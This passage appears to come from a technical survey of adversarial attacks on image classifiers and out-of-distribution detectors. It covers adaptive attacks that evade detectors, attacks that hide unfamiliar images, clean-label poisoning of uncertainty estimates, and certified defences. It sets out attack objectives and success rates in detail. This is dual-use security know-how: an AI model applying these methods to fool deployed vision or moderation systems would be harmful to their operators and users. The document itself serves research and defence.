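The attacks described so far target only the classifier, while an adaptive attack also targets the detector. The attacker studies how the defence works, writes an objective that is low only when the image both fools the classifier and passes the detector, and adjusts the image to minimise that objective. An evaluation without an adaptive attack shows only that the detector can recognise the attacks its designers tried.

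Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including ones based on feature density and dropout. They considered three kinds of attacker. The first does not know that there is a detector. The second knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters, and builds a copy to practise on. The third knows the detector and all its parameters.

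Their basic attack looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2+c\,\ell(x'),\qquad \ell(x')=\max\Bigl(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Bigr).$$

The first term keeps the change to the original $x$ small. In the second, $Z$ gives the logits and $t$ is the class the attacker wants. The loss $\ell$ falls as the logit of $t$ rises relative to the others and stops falling once its lead reaches $\kappa$, so the attack does not distort the image further just to raise the model's confidence. The constant $c$ balances the two terms.

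To defeat the density detector, they added a term for it:

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2+c\,\bigl(\ell(x')+\ell_2(x')\bigr),\qquad \ell_2(x')=\max\bigl(-\log\hat K(x')-\epsilon,\;0\bigr)$$

They set $\epsilon$ to the median of $-\log\hat K$ over the training images. The new term is positive while the image's density is lower than that of the median training image, and zero otherwise. The optimiser therefore keeps changing the image until the network misclassifies it and its density is higher than that of half the training images. Borji's 2026 attack on Mahalanobis distance has the same form but penalises the distance instead of low density.

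The added term was unnecessary on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the attacked images had a higher density than the originals even when the attacker ignored the detector. Feinman and colleagues had found that density fell in at least 70% of CIFAR-10 cases for every attack they tested.

Dropout was harder to evade. It flagged 75% of attacked images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker was unaware of it. The first adaptive attack combined the uncertainty score and the logits in one objective function, but dropout still flagged 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner attributed the attack's failure to this objective. The uncertainty score depends on probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no value of the weight $c$ balanced the two terms.

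They then dropped the uncertainty score from the objective altogether. If the network gives the same wrong answer whichever units are off, the uncertainty will be low anyway. They fixed $K$ random dropout patterns, which give $K$ ordinary networks with logits $Z_1,\dots,Z_K$, and minimised the sum of their losses:

$$\ell'(x')=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

This attack fooled both the classifier and the detector 98% of the time. The table compares the average distortion, measured as the straight-line distance $\lVert x'-x\rVert_2$, with and without a detector.

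| Detector | Images | Attacks flagged, attacker unaware | Distortion, no detector | Distortion, attacker knows detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Detector network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Feature density | MNIST | No rate given | 2.05 | 3.81 |
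| Dropout | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | About 0.2 | 1.1 |

Attacks on CIFAR-10 needed about five times as much distortion to evade the dropout detector, and Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten defences that was not completely broken. They also said that evading it on MNIST took more distortion than evading any other defence, although their own figure for feature density is slightly higher. People begin to notice changes of this size on MNIST, but the changes on CIFAR-10 were still invisible, so a person checking the images would not have caught them.

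The extra distortion may be needed because the attacker can't predict which units dropout will turn off, so the image has to fool many networks at once. That is nearly as hard as fooling a network with unknown weights, so keeping the weights secret adds little protection. MNIST images made against one dropout network fooled another, trained on different data, 90% of the time. Raising the distortion to 4.23 increased this to 98%.

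Some of the other detectors relied on incidental features of the data. One used principal component analysis, which re-expresses images as weighted combinations of patterns ordered by how much they vary. Adversarial digits had unusual weights on the patterns that vary least. Carlini and Wagner found that these patterns mostly describe the border of the image, where real MNIST digits are almost always black and standard attacks leave faint marks. An attacker can avoid this detector by leaving the border unchanged. The difference also disappeared on CIFAR-10. They concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial images from natural ones. Adversarial images may still lie off the manifold, but none of the ten detectors measured this reliably.

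### Gaussian processes and Bayesian networks

If dropout fails because it approximates Bayesian uncertainty badly, a better Bayesian model, such as a Gaussian process, might do better. A Gaussian process represents many functions that could explain the training data and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree about a new input. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) reported in *How Wrong Am I?* that even untuned uncertainty thresholds on Gaussian process models rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios.

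A year later, much of the same group built an attack that takes the uncertainty into account. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, searched for the smallest change $\delta$ that satisfies two conditions:

$$\min_\delta \lVert\delta\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{conf}(x+\delta)>0.95,\quad \mathrm{unc}(x+\delta)\le \mathrm{unc}(x)$$

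The first condition requires high confidence in the wrong class, and the second requires the model to be at least as certain about the altered input as about the original. Any uncertainty threshold that accepts the original therefore also accepts the altered input.

The attack fooled the Gaussian process every time, though confidence was often just below the target, at about 0.948. The condition on uncertainty required only slightly larger perturbations. In distinguishing 3s from 8s, the average perturbation was 0.030 with the condition and 0.029 without it. For spam messages, it was 0.008 with the condition and 0.006 without it.

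Grosse and colleagues then tested the same inputs on a Bayesian neural network that the attack had never used. The network misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. When it misclassified inputs from a standard attack on an ordinary network, by contrast, it was usually uncertain. The two Bayesian models apparently respond to similar features, so an attacker can create inputs using one and use them against the other.

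These were small two-class tasks, with only 750 examples for the Gaussian process, and the results for the Bayesian network are histograms without a detection rate. The results show that a more thoroughly Bayesian model can be wrong with high confidence and low uncertainty, but they don't measure how often this would happen with a large modern one.

### Prior networks

Another response was to train the network to be uncertain on chosen inputs. In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) argued that dropout gives the designer no direct control over where the network is uncertain. A prior network outputs a positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class. Together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$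 is the sum of the $\alpha_c$ over all classes. A larger $\alpha_0$ means greater confidence in the predicted probabilities.

With three classes, the output (101, 1, 1) gives the first class a probability of 0.98. The outputs (50, 50, 50) and (1, 1, 1) both give each class a probability of one third, but the sum $\alpha_0$ is 150 for the first and 3 for the second. The larger sum indicates a familiar but ambiguous image, and the smaller one an unfamiliar image. Training rewards concentrated outputs on ordinary images and flat ones on images from an outside dataset. An attacker must then change the predicted class while keeping several measures of uncertainty normal.

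Malinin and Gales counted an attack as successful only if it both changed the prediction and evaded the detector, which reflects practical use better than scoring the two separately. They reported that prior networks clearly outperformed dropout, that attacks with full knowledge of the detector were hard to construct, and that evasive attacks without access to the model failed entirely. In a follow-up, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, they also trained the network on adversarial images to give the correct class with raised uncertainty. They claimed that successful adaptive attacks on this network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 took more computation than attacks on networks using dropout or standard adversarial training, which trains a classifier on perturbed images with their correct labels.

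The claim is about how hard the detector is to evade, and any estimate of that depends on how good the attack is. The first adaptive attack on dropout also made the detector seem strong, but an attack with a different objective then succeeded.

### When the adaptive attack is too weak

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, none of them prior networks, and reduced the accuracy of every one well below what had been claimed. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one.

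One of the thirteen works on a principle close to dropout, but adds the randomness to the image instead of the network. It assumes that random noise $\delta$ changes the logits of an adversarial image more than those of a natural one. For the predicted class $y$ and another class $i$, its score is the sum of

$$s_1=\mathbb{E}_\delta\bigl[z(x+\delta)_i-z(x+\delta)_y\bigr]\quad\text{and}\quad s_2=z(x)_y-z(x)_i,$$

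where $z$ gives the logits. The first part is high if noise often changes the answer, and the second is high if the network is unusually confident. Projected gradient descent keeps raising confidence and so produces a conspicuous $s_2$. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop just across the class boundary, where noise easily reverses the answer, and so produce a conspicuous $s_1$. The detector caught both for these reasons, and its designers reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

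Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a real image of another class and altered the attacked image until its logits matched those of the real one. The model then gave the attacked image the wrong label with ordinary confidence. Detection fell to 17% with one source of noise and to 10% with a more computationally demanding version that used ten. When they averaged over the noise while matching the logits, detection fell to 0%, below the detector's false-alarm rate on natural images.

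An attack can also fail because its objective is hard to optimise. Another of the thirteen defences deliberately made the network's output jump with tiny changes in the input, so that gradients gave no useful direction. Its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack for their adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging gradients over 20,000 random perturbations at each step. They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and need careful tuning to each defence. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works unless the attacker has tried several objectives.

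### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, found a way to check claims about detectors without building an attack. He calls a detector robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on an image $x$ if it accepts $x$ with the correct label and either rejects or correctly labels every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. He constructs from any such detector a classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ and never rejects an image.

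Given a possibly altered image $\hat x$, the classifier first runs the detector. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the classifier uses its label. Otherwise, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

Suppose the attacker has moved $\hat x$ no further than $\varepsilon/2$ from the original $x$. The search must find something, because $x$ itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Any image $x'$ that it finds satisfies

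$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon.$$

The detector is robust up to $\varepsilon$, so if it accepts $x'$, the label must be correct. For the same reason, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The classifier is inefficient because it has to search every nearby image, which is intractable for a neural network. But it uses the detector unchanged and needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that this matters because current evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. A claim that a detector is very robust therefore implies that a classifier exists whose robustness would surprise experts, even if running it would take too much computation to be practical.

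He applied this check to 14 published detectors and compared the implied classifiers with the best adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training is a sensible baseline because, according to *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), it is one of the few defences that have kept any advantage under adaptive testing. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far better than the state of the art. On CIFAR-10, the results of Feinman and colleagues implied a classifier with at least 43% accuracy at half their perturbation size, compared with 36% for the best known classifier at that size. For the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, the figures were 81% and 59%.

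Researchers had tested most of these detectors only against fixed attacks. Tramèr treats the results as claims about the worst case, though some of the designers may not have meant to claim that much. The comparison still gives a reason to doubt that those detection rates would hold under an adaptive attack, and later attacks did break many of the detectors.

The theorem leaves open the possibility of robust detection. People easily recognise slightly altered images, so robust classification is presumably possible too, and an unexpectedly good detector could be a real breakthrough. Under the theorem, detectors can still handle perturbations twice as large as classifiers can at the same accuracy. The theorem also does not cover some attacks, such as putting a sticker or patch on an image, because the proof needs a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality and the usual measure for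 these attacks does not.

The definition of robustness also allows too much rejection, because a detector must accept the untouched image but may reject every altered copy. A detector could therefore meet the definition perfectly and still let an attacker who wants to create false doubt trigger a rejection with a change nobody can see. The theorem assumes that every image has a correct label, so it does not apply to unfamiliar images, where rejection is the only right response.

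## Hiding unfamiliar images from detectors

An OOD detector should reject every image that belongs to none of the network's classes. To get such an image accepted, an attacker can start with one that the detector correctly rejects and alter it until its score is typical of familiar images. The reverse attack alters an image that the network could have handled until the detector rejects it.

Karunanayake and colleagues define a robust detector in a way that covers both attacks. If $g(x)=1$ means that the detector accepts $x$ as familiar, a robust detector satisfies, for every change $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$,

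$$g(x+\delta)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x \text{ is familiar,}\\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is unfamiliar.}\end{cases}$$

Tramèr's definition allowed a detector to reject every altered copy of a familiar image. This one counts such a rejection as a failure.

### Following the gradient of the score

Both attacks apply projected gradient descent to the detector's score. One hides an unfamiliar image by making it score as less strange, and the other makes a familiar image score as more strange. The attacker does not need to choose a target class, because the attack succeeds if the detector misjudges the image, whichever class the network assigns.

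Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, gives one example of an unfamiliar image made to seem familiar to a detector and one of the reverse. His detector measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest training class in the features of a large vision transformer. The familiar images, from CIFAR-100, typically have a distance of about 1,000, while photographs from CIFAR-10, which has different classes, have a distance of about 2,800. A small perturbation reduced the distance of an aeroplane photograph from 2,800 to 600, well below the typical distance for CIFAR-100. Perturbing a photograph of a crab, one of the 100 familiar classes, increased its distance from 1,000 to 2,800.

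### Why low confidence is a poor alarm

Many detectors flag an image when the network's confidence is low. An attacker can evade them without using the gradient of the detector's score. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) chose a random target class for each unfamiliar image and used projected gradient descent to make the network assign the image to that class. This attack also raises the network's confidence in the target class, so the detector does not flag the image. In their examples from a CIFAR-10 network, the attack raised the mean confidence on unfamiliar images from 0.53 to 1.00, compared with 0.99 for real CIFAR-10 images.

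They tested ODIN, then one of the strongest detectors. ODIN first takes a small step on the image towards higher confidence. It then divides the logits by a temperature $T$ of 1,000 before computing the maximum softmax probability. At such a high temperature, all $K$ probabilities are close to $1/K$, and the score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{z_{\max}-\bar z}{T}\right),$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit and $\bar z$ is the average. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the score is 0.33367. ODIN therefore measures how far the top logit stands above the average. An attack that raises the logit of the target class relative to the others increases this score too.

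Sehwag and colleagues tested ODIN at a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. It caught more than 78% of the unaltered images from every unfamiliar set they tried. When they perturbed images from ImageNet, ODIN missed 68.8% of them at a perturbation size of 8 (on the 0–255 brightness scale) and 97.4% at size 16. At size 16, it also missed 98.7% of perturbed photographs from the internet and 99.8% of perturbed handwritten digits. It missed only 4.2% of perturbed noise images, but with a different underlying network it missed nearly all of them.

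A second detector, which relies on a network trained to give nearly equal probabilities to synthetic images near the boundaries between classes, did better. It missed at most 47.5% of the attacked images, and the rate stayed well below 100% even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation. But an attacker with no limit could replace the image with a real photograph of a cat, which the detector would almost certainly accept. The low rate therefore suggests that the attack searched poorly for perturbations. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the network's gradients gave the attack too little information.

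Sehwag and colleagues argue that an attacker who starts with an unfamiliar image may still limit the perturbation to preserve the image's content, so that an altered company logo, for example, still looks like a logo to people passing by. They printed altered logos and invented signs, and a traffic-sign network classified them as real traffic signs under varied lighting and angles. The attack with invented signs, which put no limit on the size of the perturbation, succeeded 95.2% of the time.

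Adversarially trained classifiers are also easier to attack from unfamiliar starting images. One CIFAR-10 network's adversarial training had covered only changes to CIFAR-10 images. Attacks of size 8 on this network reached the target class for 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images, 54.9% of photographs from another dataset, VOC12, and 87.9% of random noise images.

### Making ordinary images look strange

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, attacked familiar and unfamiliar images in the same test. In their example of a hidden image, a car's detector accepts a mailbox as familiar, and its classifier then labels the mailbox as a stop sign. In the reverse attack, the detector rejects a real stop sign, and the car does not take the correct action.

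For detectors that use the softmax probabilities $F_1,\dots,F_K$, the attacker minimises one of two losses:

$$\ell_{\text{familiar}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log F_i,\qquad \ell_{\text{unfamiliar}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}F_i\log F_i$$

The first loss is smallest when all classes have the same probability, so minimising it makes the prediction for a familiar image look uncertain. The second loss is the entropy, which is smallest when one class has all the probability, so minimising it makes the prediction for an unfamiliar image look certain. With two classes, moving the probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) lowers the first loss from 1.20 to 0.69. Moving them back lowers the second from 0.69 to 0.33.

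Chen and colleagues allowed changes of at most one brightness level out of 255 and ran the attack for ten steps. On CIFAR-10, this cut the AUROC from 0.916 to 0.103 for the maximum softmax probability and from 0.885 to 0.325 for the Mahalanobis detector. The strongest existing method they tested fell from 0.986 to 0.343. It combined ODIN with outlier exposure, which trains the network to give equal probabilities to a large set of outside images. All three attacked values are below 0.5 because the attack shifts the scores of both groups so far that familiar images usually look stranger to the detector than unfamiliar ones.

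AUROC understates the damage to detectors for traffic signs, which seemed to withstand attacks better. The Mahalanobis detector kept an AUROC of 0.70 under attack, but any threshold low enough to accept 95% of the attacked signs also accepted 100% of the attacked unfamiliar images. An operator who set such a threshold to limit false alarms during the attack would have detected none of those images.

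An attacker's only aim can also be to cause false alarms. Sehwag and colleagues attacked Clarifai's commercial content moderation service, which sorts images into "safe" and four objectionable classes, such as "gore" and "drugs". They started with 30 harmless images of digits, clothes and noise that the service classified as safe. Using the confidence scores it returned, they altered every image so that the service classified it as objectionable, with a mean confidence of 0.7. This took 3,000 queries on average. Someone with many fake accounts could upload such images in bulk and force human moderators to spend their time on safe content. The target here was a classifier rather than an OOD detector, but false alarms from a detector would waste reviewers' time in the same way.

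### Large pretrained models

Later detectors use the features of much larger networks pretrained on millions of varied images. The best of these detectors reached an AUROC of 0.98 at telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.96 for people. Fort tested whether this accuracy also made the detectors harder to attack. He altered 128 unfamiliar images with 30 gradient steps and measured how well each detector separated them from unaltered CIFAR-100 images.

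One of his detectors uses the relative Mahalanobis distance. It subtracts the image's distance from the training data as a whole, $\mathrm{MD}_0$, from its distance to class $k$:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(x)=\mathrm{MD}_k(x)-\mathrm{MD}_0(x)$$

If a perturbation moves an image closer to everything in the training data, both distances fall and the difference between them may hardly change. This may be why the relative distance was harder to manipulate.

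Another detector uses CLIP and needs no training on the familiar images. It scores an image by taking its highest similarity to the name of any familiar class and subtracting its highest similarity to the name of any unfamiliar class, so the user has to know in advance what kinds of unfamiliar images to expect.

The table gives the results when no pixel changes by more than one brightness level.

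| Detector | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with class names | CIFAR-10 | 0.947 | Below 0.10 |
| Maximum softmax probability | CIFAR-10 | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| Mahalanobis distance | House numbers | 0.994 | 0.345 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | House numbers | 0.972 | 0.432 |

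Images of house numbers look much less like CIFAR-100 than CIFAR-10 photographs do, and without an attack the Mahalanobis detector identifies them as unfamiliar almost perfectly. Under attack, it did worse on them than on CIFAR-10. A detector's accuracy at separating two kinds of natural image is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to fool. Images less similar to the training data may also be easier to hide, but Fort calls the evidence for this weak because it comes from one pair of datasets.

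Averaging the scores of two different networks helped somewhat. With the relative distance, the networks fell to 0.70 and 0.69 on their own but only to 0.79 together, even though the attack used the gradient of their average. Fort suggests combining the relative distance with averaging as an easy partial fix. He tested only one kind of attack, with an arbitrary step size, so a better attack could lower any of these figures.

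The resolution of the image the attacker altered made a larger difference. The original photographs are 32 pixels wide, and the network needs them enlarged to 384. In the tests above, the attacker altered the enlarged image, which has 442,368 colour values. When Fort instead altered the small image, which has 3,072, and then enlarged it, the Mahalanobis detector kept an AUROC of 0.931 and the relative version 0.901, so the relative distance no longer had an advantage. A system that accepts only small images would be harder to attack than the table suggests, but many applications need the detail of large ones.

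### Training the detector on its own attacks

Hein and colleagues had already reduced confidence on noise by training on the worst point near each noise image. Chen and colleagues extended this to photographs in a method called ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure). It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{\delta}\bigl[-\log F(x+\delta)_y\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\max_{\delta}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log F(u+\delta)_i\Bigr].$$

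The first term is ordinary adversarial training on familiar images $x$ with correct classes $y$. In the second term, $u$ is an image from a large collection of web images. The search finds the point near $u$ where the network's probabilities are furthest from equal, and training makes them more equal there. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5.

To find out which parts of the method matter, Chen and colleagues also trained networks with only some of them. The table gives each network's AUROC, averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images. The attack is again limited to one brightness level and alters both familiar and unfamiliar images.

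| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.916 | 0.103 | 0.719 | 0.024 |
| Outside images, nothing perturbed | 0.985 | 0.251 | 0.877 | 0.029 |
| Familiar images perturbed, no outside images | 0.872 | 0.667 | 0.718 | 0.413 |
| Outside images added, only familiar ones perturbed | 0.978 | 0.784 | 0.846 | 0.538 |
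| ALOE: both perturbed | 0.983 | 0.913 | 0.837 | 0.612 |

Training on outside images improves detection when there is no attack, but it gives little protection against attacks unless some of the training images are also perturbed. On CIFAR-10, most of the gain under attack comes from perturbing the familiar images. Perturbing the outside images as well raises the AUROC from 0.784 to 0.913.

Using ALOE instead of outlier exposure can weaken detection when there is no attack, depending on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, both methods reach an AUROC of 0.986 when combined with ODIN. On CIFAR-100, ALOE with ODIN reaches 0.858, compared with 0.901 for outlier exposure with ODIN. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images that pass rises from 47.6% to 58.5% with ALOE. Chen and colleagues report that classification accuracy on ordinary images stayed almost the same.

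The protection is also weaker than the AUROC suggests. With ALOE and ODIN together, a threshold that accepted 95% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images still accepted 41.6% of the attacked unfamiliar ones. For CIFAR-100, the figure was 88.5%. These attacks changed images by only one brightness level, while Sehwag and colleagues used changes of 8 and 16.

ALOE does not protect the classifier from ordinary adversarial examples, which are familiar images altered so that the classifier mislabels them. Its detector flagged only 8.9% of these images on CIFAR-10, not much more than the 5% of unaltered images it flags by mistake. Chen and colleagues consider this correct behaviour, since a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Karunanayake and colleagues use the term "unified robustness" for methods that handle both unfamiliar inputs and attacks on the classifier. A system with only a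 robust OOD detector would need another defence against those attacks.

Sehwag and colleagues had tried a simpler form of adversarial training, with an extra class for unfamiliar images. The class resembles the fooling class of Nguyen and colleagues, except that training perturbs the unfamiliar images at every step. With 5,000 ImageNet images in the extra class, the success rate of attacks starting from other ImageNet images fell from 44.9% to 7.4% at size 8. Training on VOC12 photographs instead lowered it to 15.8%, so the protection partly extended to a dataset not used in training. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell by at most 1 percentage point with one outside dataset and by 3.1 points with four.

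The 7.4% includes only attacks that made the model assign the image to the class the attacker had chosen. An altered image assigned to a different familiar class would also have evaded the detector, so the true evasion rate may be higher. Sehwag and colleagues regard robustness to all unfamiliar inputs as the main unsolved problem, since the defender can train only on the ones available.

### Planting false familiarity in the training data

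An attacker who can influence the training data may not need to alter the unfamiliar image. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) noted that nobody had systematically explored how robust uncertainty estimates are. Most of the work on this question dealt with altered test inputs. In *Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023) instead poisoned the training data to create a false region of high confidence around one chosen unfamiliar input. A model trained on the poisoned data accepts that input unchanged, although it would otherwise have rejected it because of low confidence.

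"Clean-label" means that the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, so checking the labels will reveal nothing wrong. The attack also leaves the model's overall performance intact, so an ordinary test is unlikely to detect it. This distinguishes it from what *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?* (2024) calls availability attacks, where poisoned data cause errors on all kinds of input.

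The same paper describes an earlier formulation of targeted poisoning as an optimisation problem on two levels. For an attack on confidence, one could write it as

$$\max_{\Delta}\;\mathrm{conf}\bigl(x_{\text{target}};\theta^{*}(\Delta)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^{*}(\Delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}L(\theta;D+\Delta),$$

where $D$ is the training set, $\Delta$ is the set of changes to some of its examples, and $L$ is the training loss. The inner problem is the defender's training run, which produces the weights $\theta^{*}$. The outer problem is the attacker's choice of changes, which should make the resulting model as confident as possible about the target.

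The formula implies that the attacker must be able to change some training examples before training begins, know which input they will later want accepted, and predict roughly how the model will respond to the changes, for instance by training a similar model. They need no access to the system when it processes the target. Zeng and colleagues argue that this makes poisoning more practical than altering test inputs, but that depends on how well the defender guards the training data, and the poisoning works only for the chosen target. They tested the attack on image benchmarks and a detector of COVID-19 misinformation, and concluded that leading uncertainty methods could be extremely vulnerable.

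Robustness to small input changes does not prevent this attack, because the attacker never changes the input. Adversarial training on out-of-distribution images might make it harder to plant a region of high confidence, but the tests of ALOE did not include poisoned data.

Some unfamiliar images pass as familiar without any manipulation. Karunanayake and colleagues cite a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, in which a Tesla on autopilot collided with a trailer after, by their account, its vision system mistook the trailer's white side for bright sky. They call this a natural adversarial example because an unaltered scene had the effect an attacker would have wanted. An attacker can also search for such cases. On CIFAR-100, even outlier exposure with ODIN accepted 47.6% of unaltered unfamiliar images, so an attacker who needs only one to get through would have to submit about two on average.

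## Detectors with mathematical guarantees

Adversarially trained detectors such as ACET have no guarantee, and their measured robustness varies widely. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained an ACET network on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.745 when they attacked CIFAR-100 photographs to make them look familiar. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, measured 0.040 in the same kind of test, but they used a different network and different outside images, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Such detectors are also hard to test because training makes their confidence almost constant around unfamiliar images. The gradient can then be exactly zero, which stops an attack even if a region of high confidence is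 close by.

A certified bound avoids this problem because it does not depend on finding the worst change.

### Limiting confidence with a density model

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combined a classifier with two density models. One estimates how likely an image is among the familiar images, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and the other how likely it is among a large collection of outside images, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$. In their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), the probability of class $y$ is

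$$p(y|x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,q(y|x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)},$$

where $q(y|x)$ is the classifier's own softmax probability, $K$ is the number of classes and $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of outside to familiar images. If the image looks familiar, the result is close to $q$. If it looks like an outside image, every class gets close to $1/K$. The order of the classes never changes, so the model gives the same answer as the classifier alone.

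The classifier's probability can't exceed 1. Writing $r$ for $p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$, this gives

$$\mathrm{conf}(x)\le\frac{r+\lambda/K}{r+\lambda}.$$

Suppose there are 10 classes, $\lambda$ is 1, and the image is 1,000 times more likely under the outside model. Then $r=0.001$, and the confidence can't exceed $0.101/1.001$, or about 0.101, even if the classifier is certain of one class.

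Each density model is a sum of 100 Gaussians. Training keeps every Gaussian in the outside model at least twice as wide as the widest one in the familiar model. Far from the data, the familiar density therefore falls toward zero faster than the outside density, so $r$ tends to zero and the confidence tends to $1/K$. This prevents confidence from growing with distance, which Hein and colleagues proved happens in ordinary ReLU networks.

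The same bumps also limit the confidence an attacker can produce by moving the image a distance of at most $R$. In the worst case, the image gets $R$ closer to every familiar bump and $R$ further from every outside bump. For example, suppose each model has one bump of the same height. The familiar bump has width 1 and lies 6 units away, and the outside bump has width 2 and lies 4 units away. With 10 classes, the confidence limit is 0.100 for the unaltered image, 0.126 for $R=2$ and 0.852 for $R=3$, so the guarantee weakens quickly beyond a certain distance. The limit is also conservative, because an image usually can't approach all the familiar bumps and move away from all the outside ones at once.

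To test the method, Meinke and Hein took 200 images of random noise and found the largest neighbourhood of each in which CCU's confidence provably stays within 1.1 times $1/K$. They then searched these neighbourhoods for images that received high confidence, using 500 gradient steps and 50 restarts. They counted an attack as successful if the confidence exceeded the median for familiar images. On all five datasets, the attack succeeded every time against standard networks, deep ensembles, ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and outlier exposure, but never against CCU.

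They also calculated a guaranteed AUROC by assuming every noise image reaches its confidence limit. It was 0.999 with house numbers as the familiar images, 0.987 with CIFAR-100 and 0.947 with CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is lower because CCU gives 5.3% of real CIFAR-10 test images a confidence below the limit. The protection barely reduced performance in ordinary use. On CIFAR-10, CCU's error rate was 5.8%, versus 5.6% for a standard network, and its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 photographs was 0.942, versus 0.953 for outlier exposure.

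However, noise is easy to tell from photographs, and these bounds guarantee little about unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. CCU also measures distance differently from most attacks. It weights some directions far more than others, so a neighbourhood must be very large to contain every image within a fixed change per pixel. When Bitterwolf and colleagues converted the guarantee to changes of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, it became useless even for noise. An attack of that size cut CCU's AUROC on CIFAR-100 photographs from 0.930 to 0.233.

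### Propagating intervals through the network

For photographs, Bitterwolf and colleagues used interval bound propagation. It starts with the range each pixel can take, from $x-\varepsilon$ to $x+\varepsilon$, and calculates a range for every unit in each successive layer. With weights $W$ and constants $b$, the upper limits of a layer are

$$\overline z_k=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_k^{+}\,\overline z_{k-1}+W_k^{-}\,\underline z_{k-1}+b_k\bigr),$$

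where $W^{+}$ contains the positive weights and $W^{-}$ the negative ones. A unit is highest when the inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and those with negative weights at their lower limits. Swapping the limits gives the lowest value.

If two pixels, $a=0.5$ and $b=0.4$, can each change by 0.1, a unit that computes $2a-b$ lies between 0.3 and 0.9, and a unit that computes $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the next layer subtracts the second unit from the first, the interval method gives an upper limit of $0.9-0.4=0.5$, but the difference equals $a-b$, which is at most 0.3. The limit is too high because the method treats the two units as independent, in effect letting $a$ be 0.6 in one and 0.4 in the other. The bound is always valid, but it gets looser as layers are added.

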